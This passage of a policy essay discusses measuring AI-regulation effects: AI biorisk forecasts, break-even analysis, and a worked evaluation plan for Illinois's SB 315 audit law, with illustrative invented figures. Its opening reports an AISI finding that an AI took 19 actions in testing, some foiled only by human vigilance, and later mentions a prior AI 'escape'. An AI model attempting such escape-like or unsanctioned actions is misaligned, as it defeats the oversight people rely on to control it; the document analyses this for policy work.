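- how many successful attempts grow into a catastrophe
- how much of the total risk comes from routes that the test doesn't cover

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the July behavior is in other contexts or outside testing. On the second point, it found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because even if the 19 had been independent, a true success rate as high as 15% would produce no successes about one time in 20. AISI adds that several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was vigilant. There is no data on the third point.

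Researchers have tried to build this kind of link for biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which 45 people planned a biological attack, some with internet access alone and others with a language model as well. The paper reports that the teams with a language model didn't produce significantly better plans. The models in that experiment are now very old. The paper also notes that knowledge is only one part of what an attacker needs.

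*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts a test result into an estimated number of deaths. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The estimated annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is equivalent to 12,000 more deaths a year on average, or a loss of about $100 billion. The calculation draws on historical cases and expert judgment, so it can show what a test result might imply, but nobody has checked the final step against experience.

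### A forecast of biological risk

When the link depends on judgment, an evaluator can ask for that judgment directly, in numbers and with a date. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some condition holds, such as a government adopting a rule. The difference between a forecast with the rule and one without it is an estimate of the rule's effect.

The largest study of this kind on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, 27 of whom had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised the estimate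 for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached certain capabilities, and for some of these with safeguards in place.

| Scenario | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was that frontier models would have to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other was a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The two together removed 0.85 percentage points of risk, or about two-thirds. (This is the difference between two medians, and the median of the individual experts' estimated reductions may differ.)

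### What can be scored

Participants also forecast when AI would reach these capabilities, and one result is already clear. Most expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts who made this large error about the speed of AI progress could still be right about whether screening DNA orders would stop an attacker.

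Since AI has now passed the virology test, the condition for the 1.5% forecast appears to hold. Forecasts of rare events, however, are nearly as hard to score as the laws themselves. We will know at the start of 2029 whether there was an epidemic in 2028, but a year without one would have a probability of 98.5% if the risk was 1.5% and 99.7% if it was 0.3%, so it would raise the odds of the lower figure by a factor of only 1.01.

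The forecast effect of the safeguards can't be scored, even in principle. Suppose AI does enable half of non-experts to make influenza, and governments adopt both safeguards. The 0.4% forecast then applies to the actual world, and the 1.25% forecast applies to a world without the safeguards, which nobody can observe. Even a perfect record on the policies governments choose would not prove that the forecasters are right about the alternatives.

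Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate, because governments are more likely to adopt a rule when danger is high. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and mandatory screening halves the annual risk in either case.

| | Annual risk without screening | Annual risk with screening | Chance that governments adopt screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 2% | 1% | 80% |
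| Calm world | 0.2% | 0.1% | 20% |

Someone who hears only that governments have adopted screening should conclude that the world is probably dangerous. The correct forecast is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 0.82%. If governments haven't adopted screening, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.56%. A reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that screening increases the risk. Forecast organizers can prevent this by asking participants to imagine that a lottery decides whether governments adopt screening.

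Forecasters can also predict an outcome that can be observed both with and without a rule. If some countries require DNA companies to screen orders and others don't, investigators could place 100 disguised orders for dangerous DNA in each group. Forecasters might predict that companies will fill 40 of the orders in countries without the requirement and 10 in countries with it. The results would show within months whether the forecasters understand how the requirement affects which orders are filled, but not whether stopping those orders prevents epidemics.

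Forecasts need to be scored even when forecasters agree. Experts and generalists gave similar answers in the 2025 study but very different ones in an earlier tournament by the same institute. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biorisk expert put the risk of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median generalist put it at 0.01%. At least one group was badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the absence of an extinction.

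### Break-even analysis

A legislature may have to decide without a trustworthy estimate of a rule's effect. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit for AI rules when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. Break-even analysis is one of the approaches they consider. It starts from the cost and works backward to how much the rule would have to achieve:

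smallest worthwhile reduction in annual risk = annual cost of the rule ÷ damage from one catastrophe

One example is a rule that costs $1 billion a year. The bioterrorism estimate of 12,000 deaths and $100 billion in losses implies about $8.3 million per death and about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

| Catastrophe | Damage | Reduction in annual risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic that kills 100,000 people | $0.8 trillion | 0.12 percentage points |
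| Epidemic that kills 1.4 million people | $12 trillion | 0.0085 percentage points |
| Death of everyone in the US, at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion | 0.00003 percentage points |

The 2025 panel expected the two safeguards to reduce the risk by 0.85 points, which is about seven times the first threshold and 100 times the second. So even if the panel overestimated the effect fivefold, safeguards at this price would be worth having in the scenario it considered. This conclusion depends on the scenario, because if the risk without safeguards were only 0.1%, no rule could reduce it by 0.12 points.

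Government estimates can supply the cost. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) put the net social value of the regime then under consultation at minus £351.1 million. To break even, the regime would have had to prevent that much harm on top of any benefits already in the estimate. If a catastrophe would cost the country £1 trillion, the regime would have had to lower its probability by 0.035 percentage points, or about one in 2,800, over the period of the assessment.

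Under this method, opponents of the regime have to argue that it would reduce the risk by less than one in 2,800, that a catastrophe would cost less than assumed, or that the regime would cost more. Objecting that its benefits are uncertain is not enough. But calculating the break-even figure provides no evidence that the regime would reduce the risk by that much.

### Acting without a test of the final outcome

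The case for acting anyway is mostly about the size of the possible loss. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates from the value people place on their own survival that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person in the US. If AI poses a risk of that size over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP each year could be justified. In most versions of his model, at least 1% is justified without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without a special philosophy about the far future. Gibson and Tang think it reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution.

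People who want strong evidence before a costly rule is adopted can object that this reasoning could justify almost any rule. The threshold in the last row of the break-even table is one in about 3.4 million, and a supporter of nearly any AI rule could claim to meet it. A duty to publish electricity use would pass if somebody asserted that it had a tiny effect on the risk of extinction and nobody could disprove it. The objection also applies to Jones's figures, because the amount of spending he finds justified depends on how effective the spending is. If the money removes only a tenth of the risk, the justified amount falls from 5% of GDP to about 0.5%.

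A rule might also increase the risk, for example by shifting development to less careful companies. Suppose a rule that costs $1 billion a year has a 60% chance of lowering the annual risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.002 points, less than the 0.0085 points needed in the case of the larger epidemic, even though the rule would probably lower the risk.

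I think the case for adopting a rule is strong when the rule is cheap and acts on a known step toward the harm, as screening DNA orders does. The case is weaker when the rule is expensive or could plausibly backfire. Imagining a larger catastrophe doesn't strengthen it, because the damage from backfiring grows as much as the benefit.

Gibson and Tang suggest treating regulation as a real option, an investment that the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and has a 50% chance of producing benefits of $1.5 billion a year and a 50% chance of producing none. Over ten years, the expected benefit is $7.5 billion and the cost is $10 billion, so the legislature should reject the rule. But if a review after two years can show whether the rule works, the legislature can repeal it if it doesn't. The expected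 cost then falls to $6 billion ($2 billion for the first two years, plus a 50% chance of another $8 billion). The expected benefit is still $7.5 billion, so the rule is worth trying.

The whole gain depends on whether the review can tell a useful rule from a useless one. Two years without a catastrophe can't settle that, because they are only 1.01 times as likely under a rule that halves a 1% annual risk as under a rule that does nothing. The review would have to rely on warning signs or test results that the legislature chose in advance.

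## A worked plan for an audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. This requirement, the law's main new duty, starts in 2028, so an evaluator still has time to measure a baseline and decide which verdict each possible result would support before anyone knows the results.

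### What SB 315 requires

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as using the same template as the California and New York laws, with audits and stronger channels for internal whistleblowers as the main additions. AEI's October 2026 comparison of the three laws calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Audits go further by having someone outside the company check whether it keeps its published promises.

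The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) requires audits of companies above the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53's main duties. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

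| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2029 |

Illinois can penalize a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own safety framework, but only the attorney general can sue. Fortune (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own policies, so a developer with weak policies could pass easily.

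The audit duty and the duty to publish and follow a framework both begin on January 1, 2028, which would normally make their effects impossible to separate. But SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, so for them the audit is the main change.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Under SB 315, developers choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

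The researchers worked with the regulator and all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half the plants under a reformed system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
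- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

The engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors there had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% of their own readings above it.

| Outcome | Usual audits | Effect of the reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower |
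| Average pollution, about six months after the last audits | — | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Readings truly within the limit at that time | 57% | 2.7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors.

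The plants then polluted less, probably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. These plants often stayed above the limit even after large cuts. The size of the average fall is uncertain because it partly depends on a few plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had evidence that the readings were genuine.

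If the only primary outcome had been the share of readings within the limit, the experiment would have found no clear effect on pollution. An evaluator of SB 315 who counts only kept and broken commitments could similarly miss an improvement, because a developer might reduce a serious failure to a minor one and still break its commitment.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomized the bonus separately. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300.

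### What carries over to AI

SB 315's audits resemble Gujarat's usual audits more than the reformed ones. The Act bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. Gujarat also had safeguards, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and loss of certification for false reports, but they didn't keep the usual audits honest.

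The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it doesn't show whether having audits is better than having none. It's also much easier to measure smoke from a chimney twice than to judge twice whether a developer tested a model adequately. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, while SB 315's fines are small for the companies it covers, so even a truthful audit might change less in Illinois.

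Frontier AI will probably have only a few qualified auditors, whereas dozens of firms audited the Gujarat plants. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but point out that in the US that incentive hasn't reliably kept auditors honest without oversight.

### The claim and the measurements

The claim for this plan, with invented figures, is:

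> By the end of 2029, SB 315's audits will cut the rate at which large frontier developers break their safety commitments from 40% to 20%.

The plan assumes eight large developers, which is also an invented number. The true number should become clear in 2027, when these companies must register with the state's emergency management agency and the agency must publish a list of them.

The evaluator saves each developer's framework as it stands on January 1, 2027, and randomly selects 25 commitments that are specific enough that two people would agree on what keeping them involves. The evaluator's team checks them in 2027 and again in late 2029, and a second team repeats a random fifth of the checks. If a developer deletes a commitment and stops honoring it, the commitment counts as unmet.

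The auditors' own reports can't be the outcome measure because none will exist for 2027, and the Gujarat results are a good reason not to rely on them afterwards. The secondary outcomes include the seriousness of each failure, rated on a fixed scale. All of these outcomes measure compliance rather than harm.

Company records from the first half of 2026 could show whether developers improved their compliance before the 2027 baseline. SB 53 already applied during that period, and Pritzker had not yet signed SB 315.

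### How many checks eight developers can supply

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the evaluator needs this many independent checks in each period:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 81

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive, the 0.84 sets the power, and the 0.3 is the average of the two rates. Eight developers with 25 commitments each give 200 checks, which looks like plenty.

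But the checks aren't independent. A badly run company tends to break many commitments at once, so the 25th check there adds less information than the first. Suppose the correlation between checks within a company is 0.1. The 200 checks are then worth only:

200 ÷ (1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 59 independent checks

With 59, the chance of detecting the fall is about 66%. Checking more commitments helps surprisingly little.

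| Commitments checked per developer | Total checks | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 59 |
| 50 | 400 | 68 |
| 100 | 800 | 73 |
| No limit | No limit | 80 |

With eight developers and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80, however many checks are run on each developer. The plan needs 81, which eleven developers with 25 checks each would supply.

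### Comparing each developer with itself

That calculation treats the developers in 2027 and 2029 as two unrelated groups. In fact they are the same companies, and a developer that was unusually careless in 2027 will probably still be fairly careless in 2029. If the evaluator calculates each developer's change and then averages the eight changes, much of the difference between companies cancels out:

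equivalent independent checks = 8 ÷ (0.1 × (1 − persistence) + 0.9 ÷ 25)

Persistence is the correlation between companies' general levels of compliance in the two years. The first term in the brackets is the variation between companies that doesn't cancel, and the second is the chance variation due to the evaluator's draw of 25 commitments.

| Persistence | Equivalent independent checks per period | Chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% |
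|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 143 | 90% |
| 1 | 222 | 98% |

The chances in the last column account for the stricter test needed because eight changes give only a rough estimate of how much developers vary. Nobody knows the true persistence yet, but it will be lower if the audits affect some companies much more than others.

This comparison solves most of the problem of numbers, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the audit law. New York's law, the lawsuit against OpenAI and developers' fear of another escape could all improve compliance between 2027 and 2029. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that no other US jurisdiction requires such audits, but other states can't serve as a comparison group because the same companies operate there.

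### A lottery for topics or auditors

An evaluator could get a counterfactual from within each company. After the baseline, a lottery would select 12 or 13 of each developer's 25 commitments, and auditors would examine these thoroughly in both years. The other commitments would get only the minimum check the Act requires. Auditors usually vary the depth of their checks, so this is probably legal, but developers and auditors would have to agree to it.

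In 2029 the evaluator compares the 100 selected commitments with the other 100. Both groups come from the same eight companies in the same year, so general differences between companies cancel. Each group therefore gives about as much information as 111 independent checks (100 ÷ 0.9), comfortably more than 81.

This comparison measures the added effect of a thorough audit over a light one, not the effect of the whole law. It would understate that added effect if engineers also fixed similar problems among the unselected commitments, and overstate it if they neglected those commitments to prepare for the audit. The trend in the unselected commitments since 2027 would provide some evidence of either.

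Randomly assigning auditors would address the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment examined, but it would require volunteers or an amendment to the Act. If four developers were assigned an auditor and four chose their own, there would be 70 ways to divide the companies, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance 1.4% of the time. A weaker result would prove little, but the evaluator could still learn something by counting the broken commitments each auditor missed.

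### Four verdicts

The plan should make the lottery its primary comparison if the developers agree to one. If they refuse, the evaluator has to use the before-and-after comparison and can conclude only that compliance improved while the audits were running. In either case, the same rules apply to the estimated reduction and its 95% interval. The plan sets the smallest reduction that matters at 10 percentage points, half the claimed reduction.

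| Verdict | Rule | Example, in percentage points | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The interval is above zero and the estimate is at least 10 | 16 (4 to 28) | Keep the audits and study whether they reduce harm |
| Too small to matter | The interval is above zero but entirely below 10 | 5 (1 to 9) | Redesign the audits, for example by assigning auditors |
| Refuted | The interval is entirely below 10 and includes zero or lies below it | 1 (−6 to 8) | Repeal the audit duty or replace it |
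| Undecided | Anything else | 12 (−5 to 29) | Keep the audits for now and register a larger study |

If the verdict is "supported" but the whole interval is below 20, the evaluator must add that the audits achieved less than promised. A verdict of "refuted" is a reason to drop the audit duty but not the rest of SB 315, since this study doesn't test incident reporting or whistleblower protection.

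The last two examples are both "not significant" because their intervals include zero, but only the refuted result rules out a reduction of 10 points or more. The undecided result is compatible with a reduction of 29 points, so it isn't proof that audits don't work, although people often read "not significant" as "no effect". The same caution applies to the 2.7-point rise in compliant readings in Gujarat, whose interval runs from about −3 to 8.

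Refuting the claim takes more data than supporting it. If thorough audits had no effect, the lottery with 25 commitments per developer would refute the claim only about a third of the time, and nearly all the other results would be undecided. Checking 60 commitments per developer would raise the chance of refutation in that case to about 65%. Sixty commitments may be close to the practical limit, since Zhu's study of framework revisions found about 59, including new ones, in the average pair of versions.

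The verdict also depends on whether the audits take place as the Act requires. If fewer than seven of the eight developers complete both audits and give the auditor full access, a refuted verdict counts only against the law as enforced. Federal law could also interrupt the test, because SB 315 lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead once Illinois designates them. Tam reports in *United States* that several bipartisan proposals in Congress include independent audits, though none has become law. The plan should state that if federal audits replace the Illinois ones before the final checks, the study tests the state and federal audits together.

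### Who should run the test and who should pay

A university team would be a reasonable choice to evaluate the law, under a contract that lets it publish without approval from the state or the developers. The evaluator shouldn't be the agency that administers SB 315 or any of the auditors, because they would be judging their own work.

Independent evaluators may be hard to find because the field is small. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one member of their writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of their advisers has moved to OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, though these moves don't show that anyone's work was biased.

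The plan could borrow from California's rules for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state. They may not evaluate their own previous work, or use anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the matter under audit at the same company. For SB 315, the evaluator's team could also agree not to work for any of the eight developers until a year after the final report.

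Access is a bigger obstacle than independence. SB 315 gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but an outside evaluator has no such right, and even the state receives only a redacted report. The evaluator therefore needs access agreements with the developers before the 2027 baseline. If only the more careful developers agree, the results won't apply to the others, so the evaluator should publish the names of those that refuse.

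The 400 checks would cost a modest $1.2 million, or $150,000 per developer, if each takes 20 hours at $150 an hour. SB 315 already makes large developers share the cost of administering the Act through fees to the state. If the evaluation qualifies as administration, which the Act doesn't make clear, those fees could pay for it. As in Gujarat, the money would then come from a common pool, and no developer could withhold payment from an evaluator it disliked. Otherwise the legislature or a foundation with no stake in the developers would have to pay.

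### An invented result

Suppose all eight developers agree to the lottery and complete both audits. The evaluator finds these numbers of unmet commitments, out of 25 for each developer:

| Developer | 2027 | 2029 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| G | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| H | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **80 of 200 (40%)** | **54 of 200 (27%)** | **26** |

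The average reduction is 3.25 commitments per developer, or 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 20 points. This figure combines the law's effect with the effects of anything else that might have improved compliance.

The verdict depends on comparing the 100 commitments selected by lottery with the 100 that were not. In 2027, developers had failed to keep 40 in each group. In 2029, the figures were 20 for the selected group and 34 for the other. The difference is 14 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 26. The verdict is "supported" because the whole interval is above zero, the estimate is at least 10 points, and the interval includes the promised 20.

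The evaluator can conclude that thorough audits made developers keep more of their commitments. Supporters can't claim that SB 315 halved the number of broken commitments, because the total fell by only a third. The verdict doesn't change if opponents point out that the unselected commitments also improved, from 40 unmet to 34. Other laws may have caused that improvement, or the audits may have had some effect beyond the selected commitments, in which case 14 points underestimates the audits' effect.

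Illinois would keep the audits. Other legislatures could also use the result, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But if the auditors' own reports mentioned only 12 of the 20 selected commitments that developers were still breaking, the next study should test whether auditors the state assigns and pays would find the other eight.
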